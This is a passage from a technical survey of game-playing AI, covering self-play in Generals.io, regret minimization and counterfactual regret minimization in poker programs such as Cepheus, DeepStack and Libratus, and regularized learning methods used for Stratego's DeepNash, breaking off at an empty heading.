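After 44 days of training, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of the public ladder, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The ranking put it among the best players in the world but didn't show that it was better than all of them. It played under limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could view at once. It played anonymously, which kept opponents from treating it differently but gave them little chance to study it and find a weakness.

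### First place without a population

Generals.io is a simpler strategy game with some of the same difficulties. Two players spread armies across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka and Schmid, 2026) presents an agent that reached first place among more than 5,000 players on the public ladder. Straka and Schmid dropped the league-like parts of their earlier approach and used a generic policy-gradient method with plain self-play.

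*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes an earlier version of the agent, Straka's master's project, which also began by imitating human games. Plain self-play then led it to a single, very aggressive style, which took it into the top 100 but lost to players who knew how to defend. Straka added small rewards for gaining land, armies and castles, and trained the agent against a pool of three earlier versions. Whenever it won more than 60% of its games against the pool, a new copy replaced the oldest one. This agent reached the top 25 but won only about 10% of its games against the very best humans.

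For the next version, Straka rewrote the simulator to run on graphics processors, which raised its speed from about 3,500 steps a second to about 50 million. He then removed the human games, the extra rewards and the pool. Training took a week on four processors. The agent won 815 of its first thousand rated games, beat the two top-ranked humans by 199 games to 70, and won all 20 games against the old version. By the time Straka wrote his account, it had fallen to second on the ladder, as other people had started building on his published code.

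Straka thinks the pool and the extra rewards had made up for a shortage of experience. With billions of games' worth of moves, the agent abandoned the aggressive style without them. He also cites a comparison of more than 7,000 training runs in which generic policy-gradient methods were competitive with more elaborate ones. The Generals.io results fit this view but don't isolate the effect of the population, because the network and much of the training procedure changed at the same time. Straka thinks the extra rewards, rather than the pool, probably accounted for most of the earlier agent's climb. StarCraft II is also a much larger game, and a population may matter more where no simulator can supply experience as easily.

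The agent's human opponents knew they were playing a bot, and the second-ranked player had 230 games to look for a weakness and won a quarter of them. That is better evidence than a ladder rating, but professionals played and studied KataGo for years before anyone found the ring. Straka reports no adversary trained specifically to beat his agent, so its exploitability remains unknown.

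## How did minimizing regret beat professional poker players?

Plain self-play, which trained the Generals.io agent, does not guarantee a bound on exploitability. The best poker programs also learned by playing against themselves, but they used learning rules that keep regret low. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium, which limits how much an opponent can exploit them.

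### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose the players use mixed strategies $x^1,\dots,x^T$ and $y^1,\dots,y^T$, with time averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, and compute their regrets from expected payoffs. If the row player's average regret is at most $a$ and the column player's is at most $b$, then

$$\max_x \frac1T\sum_t u_1(x,y^t)-\frac1T\sum_t u_1(x^t,y^t)\le a,$$

$$\max_y \frac1T\sum_t u_2(x^t,y)-\frac1T\sum_t u_2(x^t,y^t)\le b.$$

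On average, a fixed strategy earns the same against a series of opposing strategies as it does against their average. The two maxima are therefore $\max_x u_1(x,\bar y)$ and $\max_y u_2(\bar x,y)$. Now add the two inequalities. What the players actually earned cancels, because one player's gain is the other's loss in every round. This leaves

$$\max_x u_1(x,\bar y)+\max_y u_2(\bar x,y)\le a+b.$$

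The payoffs when $\bar x$ meets $\bar y$ also add up to zero, so subtracting them changes nothing:

$$\Big[\max_x u_1(x,\bar y)-u_1(\bar x,\bar y)\Big]+\Big[\max_y u_2(\bar x,y)-u_2(\bar x,\bar y)\Big]\le a+b.$$

Each bracket is the amount one player could gain by switching alone to a best reply. Neither can be negative, so neither can exceed $a+b$. The average strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium to within $a+b$, and neither strategy has exploitability above $a+b$.

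The theorem puts no condition on how the strategies change from round to round. Suppose both players repeatedly throw Rock, Paper, Scissors in that order. They tie every round, and no fixed throw would have done better over a full cycle, so both regrets are zero. Each player's average strategy is to play each throw a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, even though anyone who spotted the pattern could beat either player every time. Cycles in self-play do no harm here, provided the program plays the average strategy in the end. Outside zero-sum games, the players' earnings need not cancel out, and low regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

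Programs often update one player first and then update the other against the new strategy, in which case the theorem may not hold. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) repeats a counterexample from Farina, Kroer and Sandholm. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the first player wins a point from the second if both pick 1. Both players alternate between 0 and 1. If the second player's regret is measured against the first player's next choice, neither player has any regret. But the second player's average strategy picks 1 half the time, which loses half a point a round to an opponent who always picks 1, while always picking 0 would lose nothing. The paper also shows that the poker algorithms avoid this problem because their updates never make a player's strategy worse against the opponent's current one.

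### Regret matching

The theorem needs a learning rule that drives regret down. Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, is about the simplest. The player keeps a running total $R^t(a)$ of the regret for not having played each action, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals:

$$x^{t+1}(a)=\frac{\max(0,R^t(a))}{\sum_{b}\max(0,R^t(b))}.$$

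If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

Say a player throws Rock and loses to Paper. Rock earned −1, while Paper would have earned 0 and Scissors 1, so the regrets for Rock, Paper and Scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player next throws Paper with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 2/3. If the opponent now throws Rock, this mixture earns −1/3 on average. Rock would have earned 1/3 more than that and Paper 4/3 more, while Scissors would have earned 2/3 less. The total regrets become 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, so the player next throws Rock with probability 1/12, Paper with 7/12 and Scissors with 4/12.

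To see why this works, let $r(a)$ be the regret added for action $a$ in one round, and let $R(a)$ be the total before that round. The average of $r(a)$, weighted by the player's probabilities, is zero because it is the player's average payoff minus itself. The probabilities are proportional to the positive totals, so $\sum_a \max(0,R(a))\,r(a)=0$. When the positive totals are updated and squared, the cross terms therefore sum to zero, so the sum of squares grows by at most $\sum_a r(a)^2$ per round. If the payoffs of two actions never differ by more than $L$ within a round, and there are $|A|$ actions, no total can exceed $L\sqrt{|A|T}$ after $T$ rounds. The average regret is then at most $L\sqrt{|A|/T}$, which goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

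For rock-paper-scissors, $L$ is 2 and $|A|$ is 3, so two players who use regret matching are certain to have average strategies within 0.01 of equilibrium after 480,000 rounds.

### Splitting regret across a game tree

Regret matching keeps a running total for each action. In a game tree, every pure strategy counts as an action, so there are soon too many totals to store. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, which has 288 information sets but more than $10^{86}$ pure strategies.

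In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and Piccione found that a program could keep separate regrets at each information set instead. Their algorithm is called counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. It scores an action $a$ at information set $I$ by its counterfactual value,

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\sum_{z}\pi(ha,z)\,u_i(z).$$

Here $h$ runs over the nodes in the information set, and $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to $h$. The second sum is the player's expected payoff from $h$ after taking action $a$, where $z$ runs over the ends of the game. The formula leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier moves, so it values the action as if the player had been trying to reach this information set. This matters because a player who now avoids part of the game might do better to enter it and play it differently.

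The regret for an action at an information set is its counterfactual value minus that of the current mixture there. Let $R^T(I,a)$ be the total after $T$ iterations. Zinkevich and his co-authors proved that the regret for the whole game satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)\;\le\;\sum_I \max\Big(0,\max_a R^T(I,a)\Big).$$

A player can turn one complete strategy into another by changing it at one information set at a time. Each change gains at most the regret at that information set, since the player reaches it with a probability of at most one. Total regret therefore grows slowly if the regret at every information set grows slowly.

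CFR then runs as follows:

1. Start with all actions equally likely at every information set.
2. Go through the game tree and compute the counterfactual value of each action and of the current mixture.
3. Add the differences to the running totals.
4. Use regret matching at each information set to get the next strategy, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, output the average strategy. At each information set, weight every iteration by the probability that the player's own moves led there.

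The memory that counterfactual regret minimization needs grows with the number of information sets, not the number of pure strategies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the distance from equilibrium after $T$ iterations as proportional to $|\mathcal I|\sqrt{|A|}\,\Delta/\sqrt T$, where $|\mathcal I|$ is the number of information sets and $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many iterations.

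### How bluffing emerges

Kuhn poker, with its three cards and one-chip bets, is small enough to follow by hand. At the start, CFR has both players choose each action half the time. Suppose the second player holds the jack and the first player checks. The first player has the queen or the king, so checking back loses one chip. Betting wins one chip if the first player folds and loses two if the first player calls, which averages to a loss of half a chip.

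Each of the two possible deals comes up 1/6 of the time, and the first player checks half the time, so the chance of reaching this point is 1/6. Multiplying the expected payoffs by this chance gives counterfactual values of −1/12 for betting, −1/6 for checking and −1/8 for the current mixture. The regret is +1/24 for betting and −1/24 for checking. In the next iteration the program bets with the jack every time, which is a bluff.

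The same pass changes the first player's replies. If the first player checks with a queen and then faces a bet, calling breaks even on average, because the opponent is as likely to hold the jack as the king, while folding loses a chip. The new strategy therefore always calls with the queen. A bluff with the jack then loses two chips instead of one, so the regret for bluffing falls in later iterations. When bluffs become rare, calling with the queen becomes a mistake, and the strategies continue to adjust to each other.

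The averages settle where neither player gains by changing. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player always checks to begin with, and then calls a bet with the king every time and with the queen a fraction $c$ of the time. A bluff with the jack earns

$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\big[(1-c)-2c\big]=-1+\tfrac12(1-3c),$$

which equals the −1 from checking when $c$ is one third. As before, the second player bluffs with the jack one third of the time. The second player's whole advantage of 1/18 of a chip per hand comes from bluffing. A second player who never bluffed would only break even against an opponent who always checked and then called a bet with nothing but the king. The algorithm has no concept of deception. Betting the jack simply earns more than checking it whenever the opponent folds the queen too often.

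### Limit hold'em, nearly solved

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards over four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of the bets. With two players, it has $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets, or $1.38\times10^{13}$ after merging those equivalent by symmetry. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved it. The largest earlier computation, three years before, had handled a game with $3.8\times10^{10}$ information sets.

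They used a variant called CFR+. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) says that a hobbyist, Oskari Tammelin, discovered it. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after each iteration. Suppose an action has a regret of −100 and then starts to do better than the current mixture by 1 per iteration. Ordinary CFR ignores the action for another 100 iterations, while CFR+ uses it in the next one. CFR+ also updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average.

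The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines and went through the game 1,579 times. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals aim to win about 50 thousandths per hand from weaker players. Bowling and colleagues chose a threshold of one thousandth by imagining a person who plays a perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day for 70 years. If the strategy's exploitability were below the threshold, even that much play would not be enough to distinguish the person's advantage from luck at the usual level of statistical confidence.

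Cepheus uses the final strategy from training instead of the average strategy. Bowling and colleagues computed an average but found that the final strategy was less exploitable. The theorem doesn't cover this choice, but they could check it directly because hold'em is regular enough for a program to compute the best reply to a complete strategy.

They also measured the exploitability of older programs and had those programs play against Cepheus. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

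| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | – |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 was nearly twice as exploitable as Polaris, yet it lost slightly less to Cepheus. An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to find an opponent's weaknesses, so even a long match against one can fail to reveal them.

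### Why hidden cards make search harder

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points to about $10^{160}$. No program can visit them all even once. Until 2017, most programs solved a smaller version of the game that lumped together similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then treated a bet of $101, say, as a bet of $100. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 0.091 big blinds per hand.

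AlphaZero's method of searching from the current position doesn't carry over to poker, because the best strategy from some point on can depend on parts of the game that the players never reached. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a coin toss. Only the first player sees how the coin lands. That player can then sell the coin or play on. Selling earns an average of $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses an average of $0.50 if it landed tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side, and the first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

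The second player does best to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on then earns the first player $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so the first player breaks even overall. If the two selling prices were swapped, the second player should guess heads three quarters of the time. The guessing game itself is the same in both cases, so no search confined to it could find the right answer.

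Poker programs handle this by first computing a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then recomputing the strategy for parts of the game, called subgames, during play. This is called subgame solving. The obvious method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, but an opponent who hasn't can exploit the resulting strategy. Suppose the blueprint has the first player play on with 75% of heads and 50% of tails. The coin then shows heads in 60% of the cases the second player sees, so the second player's best reply is always to guess heads. Against that reply, a first player who sells every head and plays on with every tail would win an average of $0.75 a round.

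Safe subgame solving lets the opponent choose, for every private hand, between entering the recomputed subgame and taking what that hand would have earned there against the blueprint. The program solves this enlarged game, and its new strategy leaves the opponent no better off with any hand than the blueprint did. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint's second player guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. Against this strategy, the first player earns on average $0 by playing on with heads and $0.50 with tails, so a safe new strategy must not let the first player earn more than those amounts.

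This is stricter than necessary. Guessing heads a quarter of the time is optimal, but it gives the first player $0.50 for playing on with heads, which is over the limit. Exceeding the limit does no harm here, since the first player could have had the same $0.50 by selling. Brown and Sandholm therefore raise the limit for a hand by the amount the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. In the coin game, this allows the optimal strategy.

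### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, introduced by Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), uses CFR to solve the next part of the game again each time it has to act, then plays one action from the solution. It has no blueprint. It carries forward only the probability of each hand it might hold and a value for each hand the opponent might hold. It uses the opponent's values to keep the new solution consistent with the old one.

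To avoid calculating to the end of the hand, it uses a neural network. The value of a poker hand depends on what else each player might be holding, so the network takes in the shared cards, the size of the pot and both players' probabilities for every hand, and puts out a value for each hand of each player. Its creators trained it on millions of randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved. They proved that the exploitability of the method is less than

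$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the network's largest error, $T$ is the number of CFR iterations, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. The program that played humans considered only a few bet sizes, which made it fast enough but voided the guarantee.

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won by 0.492 big blinds per hand. Eleven players completed the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against a program that knows its opponent's strategy probabilities and looks for good replies, assuming that nobody will bet again. This program won more than 3 big blinds per hand from four programs of the older kind, four times what a player loses by folding every hand, but it lost more than 0.35 big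 blinds per hand to DeepStack. This result is encouraging, but a more capable program might have found a weakness in DeepStack.

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played stronger opponents than DeepStack did. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou all specialized in two-player no-limit hold'em, and they split a $200,000 prize pool based on their results. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* that the four played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017 and lost by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Libratus beat each of them individually and, by Carnegie Mellon's count, finished more than $1.8 million in chips ahead. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the two-player game, so DeepStack's larger margin does not show that it was the better program.

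Libratus computed a blueprint strategy in advance with a version of CFR that samples parts of the game tree. It followed this blueprint in the first two betting rounds and switched to subgame solving later in the hand. If the opponent made a bet that was missing from its simplified version of the game, it solved a new subgame that included the bet. In smaller test games, this method was less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding the bet to a size already in the simplified game. Each night, Libratus computed replies to some of the early bet sizes the professionals had used most and added them to the blueprint, which filled gaps they had found without modeling their mistakes.

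Search was probably decisive. Playing from its unmodified blueprint, Libratus roughly tied with Baby Tartanian8, the previous best program. With subgame solving, it won by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Brown later extended this work to six-player poker, where the theorem doesn't apply.

### One algorithm for Go and poker

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combined AlphaZero's learning loop with DeepStack's kind of search. The program of the same name runs CFR on a search tree as the tree grows. It learns from the results of its games and from solving situations that came up in earlier searches. In games without hidden information, each player assigns all probability to the one true position, so the same method works for games with and without hidden information.

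The program beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available poker program, by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 3.1 million hands. It also won 55% of its games against the best program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive they rarely see. In Go, it played at about the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional, but won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search in games where nothing is hidden, and describe this as a trade-off for generality. Their method also has to list every private state the players could be in, given what both have seen, which is easy in two-player hold'em but impractical in some other games.

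### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to, and win by capturing the opponent's king. The methods used for poker need a set containing every position the program can't rule out, every position the opponent might be unable to rule out, every position the opponent might think the program can't rule out, and so on. This set has at most 1.6 million members in two-player hold'em, because only the private cards are hidden, but it can have $10^{18}$ in Fog of War chess.

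*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) introduces Obscuro, a program that cuts this chain short. Obscuro lists the positions that fit what it has seen, often up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them to search from. It drops a position from its earlier calculations if Obscuro knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro knows the position is not the real one. It then alternates between solving the remaining game with a later variant of CFR+ and adding new positions to the tree. Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, evaluates the positions where the search stops. Obscuro runs on consumer hardware.

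Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 games against humans of varied strength. In August 2024 it played the top-ranked human, who could study the first ten games overnight before playing ten more. It won 16 games and lost 4. Zhang and Sandholm presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

Obscuro follows the theorem less strictly than the poker programs did. The positions it drops can matter, and Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that its search can make a strategy more exploitable in the worst case. It also plays the last strategy its solver reaches, although the proof of convergence covers only the average strategy. It never randomizes over more than three moves and often picks just one. It scored 70.2% against a version without this limit, a larger effect than any of the other search techniques had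 when tested alone. Brown and Sandholm had tried something similar with Libratus's blueprint. They found that dropping unlikely actions helped against opponents that don't adapt but made the program more predictable, and so more exploitable. Obscuro's match results may therefore be partly due to a change that moved it away from equilibrium.

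## Why does self-play go round in circles, and how was Stratego won?

The theorem behind the poker programs covers the average of all the strategies a learner has used. Cepheus and Obscuro did well by playing the last strategy instead. With simpler learning rules, playing the last strategy can fail, because the strategies may circle an equilibrium forever even though their average converges to it. This is a problem for programs built on neural networks, which are hard to average. Since 2020 researchers have developed methods that stop the circling by pulling each new strategy towards a reference strategy. They used these methods to build programs for Stratego, a board game with far more hidden information than poker, and in 2025 one of these programs beat the most decorated human player.

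### Why the players circle

In matching pennies, the matcher wins a point if both coins show the same side, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players show heads 80% of the time. Heads is then better for the matcher and tails for the mismatcher, so the matcher shows more heads and the mismatcher fewer. Once the mismatcher shows heads less than half the time, the matcher starts showing more tails. When the matcher mostly shows tails, the mismatcher shifts back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

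To tell whether the players are getting any closer to equilibrium, one needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero when the two strategies are the same. With the equilibrium strategy as $p$ and the current one as $q$, it grows without limit as the player abandons an action that the equilibrium uses. Let $x^*$ and $y^*$ be the equilibrium strategies. Under the replicator dynamic, $-\ln x(a)$ changes at the rate $u_1(x,y)-u_1(a,y)$. Averaging this over $x^*$, doing the same for the column player and adding the results gives

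$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big[D(x^*\|x)+D(y^*\|y)\Big]=u_1(x,y^*)-u_1(x^*,y),$$

because the payoffs when $x$ meets $y$ cancel in a zero-sum game. Now suppose the equilibrium is fully mixed, meaning that it gives every action some probability. Each equilibrium strategy then makes the opponent indifferent among all actions, so both terms on the right equal the value of the game. Their difference is zero, and the players keep exactly the distance they started with.

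In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved a general version of this result for a large family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamic. The two players need not use the same rule. In a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares the constant distance to the energy of a physical system, which also stays fixed as the system moves.

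If the equilibrium is not fully mixed, the distance falls at first as the players gradually give up the actions that no equilibrium uses. They then circle among the actions that remain. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the players can settle down only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. This circling can't be detected from regret, because each player's average regret still falls very fast, in proportion to $1/t$.

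### Why taking steps makes it worse

The replicator dynamic runs in continuous time, but a computer has to take steps. Each step of multiplicative weights follows the direction of the orbit at that moment, and a straight step from the edge of a circle, along its tangent, ends outside the circle. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows. For small steps, the increase is close to

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,u_1(a,y)+\mathrm{Var}_y\,u_2(x,b)\Big],$$

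where $\eta$ is the step size and each variance measures how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ, weighted by how often the player uses them.

Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved that two players drift towards abandoning some of their actions unless they start exactly at equilibrium. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and any constant step size up to a quarter, one can choose any probability above zero, and there is a time after which, at every later moment, at least one player uses some action with a lower probability than that. If the game has a single, fully mixed equilibrium and the steps are small enough, at least two probabilities keep falling almost to zero and recovering. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*,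 found the same movement away from equilibrium even with some step sizes that shrink over time. Garrido-Merchán's rock-paper-scissors players followed this pattern when they started near the uniform strategy and drifted away from it.

### Why not average the networks?

A program that stores its strategy in a table can keep a running average of each probability. A neural network stores parameters instead, and averaging the parameters does not average the strategies. For example, a network with one parameter $\theta$ might show heads with probability $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. A strategy of 99% heads then has $\theta\approx4.6$, and a strategy of 50% heads has $\theta=0$. The average parameter, 2.3, gives 91% heads, whereas the average of the two strategies is 74.5% heads.

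A program could keep every network it has used and pick one at random for each game, which reproduces the average exactly. But training may involve millions of updates, and storing a network for each would take an enormous amount of memory. Neural fictitious self-play, a 2016 method, trains a second network to imitate the average of past strategies. That saves memory but adds the second network's errors. It is simpler to find a learning rule whose last iterate is good.

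One such rule is a small change to multiplicative weights. Instead of the latest payoff $u(a,y^t)$, the player uses $2u(a,y^t)-u(a,y^{t-1})$, on the guess that the payoff will keep moving in the same direction. A matcher who sees the mismatcher turning away from heads therefore starts turning earlier. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the last iterate of this "optimistic" version converges to equilibrium if the equilibrium is unique and the steps are small enough. The Stratego programs instead used regularization, which adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy.

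### Changing the reward

Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) changes the payoffs of the game. Choose a reference strategy $\rho_i$ for each player, which gives every action some probability, and a strength $\alpha$. If player $i$ uses the strategy $x_i$ and plays $a_i$, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_i=r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-\alpha\ln\frac{x_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\alpha\ln\frac{x_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}.$$

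The first added term penalizes actions that the player uses more often than the reference does, and rewards those used less often. Suppose the reference is 50% heads and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A player who shows heads 80% of the time loses 0.24 each time they show heads and gains 0.46 each time they show tails. The last term gives the player whatever the opponent loses in this way and subtracts whatever the opponent gains, so the game remains zero-sum.

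R-NaD then runs the replicator dynamic on the new game. The penalty acts like friction, so the players spiral inward to a single resting point, with their distance from it shrinking at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. This point is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, so R-NaD makes it the new reference strategy and starts again.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this on matching pennies with $\alpha=0.2$ and a deliberately bad first reference, in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time. The first row below is their starting point, and the second is the resting point they report. The other rows follow from the same equations.

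| | Matcher's heads | Mismatcher's heads | Summed divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | 99.9% | 99.9% | 5.52 |
| First resting point | 89.6% | 26.3% | 0.62 |
| Second resting point | 47.2% | 38.6% | 0.03 |
| Third resting point | 47.7% | 50.1% | 0.001 |

A larger $\alpha$ makes each round faster and more stable, but leaves the resting point closer to the old reference, so the method needs more rounds. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) provides the theory. It first extended the result about endless circling to games with several moves and hidden information, then showed that changing the rewards restores convergence. This recovers the original equilibrium when that equilibrium is fully mixed.

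### Changing the update

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) leaves the game alone and changes the step the learner takes. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning …*, call the reference strategy a magnet. The next strategy is the one that maximizes

$$u(x,y^t)-\alpha D(x\,\|\,\rho)-\frac1\eta D(x\,\|\,x^t).$$

The first term favours actions that do well against the opponent's current strategy. The second pulls the player towards the magnet $\rho$, and the third limits how far the strategy can move in one step. The solution is

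$$x^{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\Big[x^t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta u(a,y^t)}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is multiplicative weights. Otherwise the player takes the multiplicative-weights step and then moves part of the way to the magnet.

Matching pennies shows the difference in one step. Both players start at 80% heads, with a step size of 0.5. The matcher's expected payoff is 0.6 for heads and −0.6 for tails, and the mismatcher's payoffs are the reverse. Multiplicative weights multiplies the matcher's 4-to-1 odds of heads by $e^{0.5\times1.2}=1.82$, giving 7.29 to 1, and divides the mismatcher's by the same factor, giving 2.20 to 1.

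If MMD uses a uniform magnet with strength 0.5, the exponent $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ is 0.8. Because the magnet gives both sides of the coin the same probability, MMD just raises the two new odds to the power 0.8, which makes them 4.90 and 1.88 to 1.

| | Matcher's heads | Mismatcher's heads | Summed divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 0.446 |
| After multiplicative weights | 87.9% | 68.7% | 0.504 |
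| After MMD | 83.0% | 65.2% | 0.336 |

Both rules move the matcher further from equilibrium and the mismatcher closer. The matcher's movement outweighs the mismatcher's under multiplicative weights but not under MMD. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues proved that each MMD step multiplies the distance to its resting point by at most $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ if the step size is at most $\alpha$ divided by the square of the largest payoff. In this example the limit is 0.8 × 0.446 = 0.357, and the actual distance is a little smaller.

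### Where a fixed magnet leads

Matching pennies flatters MMD, because the uniform magnet happens to be the equilibrium. In general, MMD with a fixed magnet comes to rest where

$$x(a)\;\propto\;\rho(a)\,e^{u(a,y)/\alpha}$$

and the matching condition holds for the opponent. With a uniform magnet, this is a quantal response equilibrium. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the concept in 1995 for players who choose better actions more often but not always. A small $\alpha$ describes players who rarely choose a worse action, and a very large one describes players who choose almost at random.

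A modified game of matching pennies shows why this differs from a Nash equilibrium. If the matcher wins 2 points instead of 1 when both coins show heads, both players show heads 40% of the time in the Nash equilibrium. Heads and tails then earn each player the same, so the formula above would make them equally likely, and the players can't come to rest there. With $\alpha=0.5$, they come to rest with the matcher at 44.9% heads and the mismatcher at 38.0%. An opponent who knows the matcher's strategy can gain 0.098 a round from it. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.05 moves the matcher to 40.4% heads and lowers this exploitability to about 0.008.

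This suggests weakening the magnet during training, or letting it trail behind the current strategy, much as R-NaD replaces its reference. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues tried both on small games. Each version's last iterate kept approaching the Nash equilibrium and did about as well as CFR, the regret method behind the poker programs, or better, though CFR+ was the strongest. But their proof covers only a fixed magnet. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD is proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium, whereas MMD is proven to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium.

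On Leduc poker, MMD took fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach the exploitability that the method in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* reached after 200,000.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until the piece fights. Each player has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The poker programs calculated a value for every hand the opponent might have, but Stratego has too many arrangements for a program to do the same.

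DeepMind's DeepNash, introduced by Perolat and colleagues in 2022, therefore did no search. One neural network chose both the starting arrangement and the moves, and learned from self-play alone. The program applied R-NaD's penalties to the rewards and approximated the replicator dynamic with a modified policy gradient. After a fixed number of updates, it gradually switched to a new reference strategy to avoid disrupting the learning. The network always gave terrible moves a small probability, so the team trained and programmed it to drop very unlikely moves.

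DeepNash learned to value information. In one game it had lost two strong pieces, but nearly all its remaining pieces were still hidden, while many of its opponent's had been revealed. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another game, it chased a strong piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its highest piece. The opponent attacked with its spy, the only piece that can capture the highest piece by attacking it, and lost the spy to the scout.

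DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform, and placed third on the site. Perolat and colleagues described this as human expert level, which was reasonable for the players it met but didn't show how it compared with the best. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most players had left Gravon by then, and that its final ranking for the year listed only 25. The opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

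### Ataraxos

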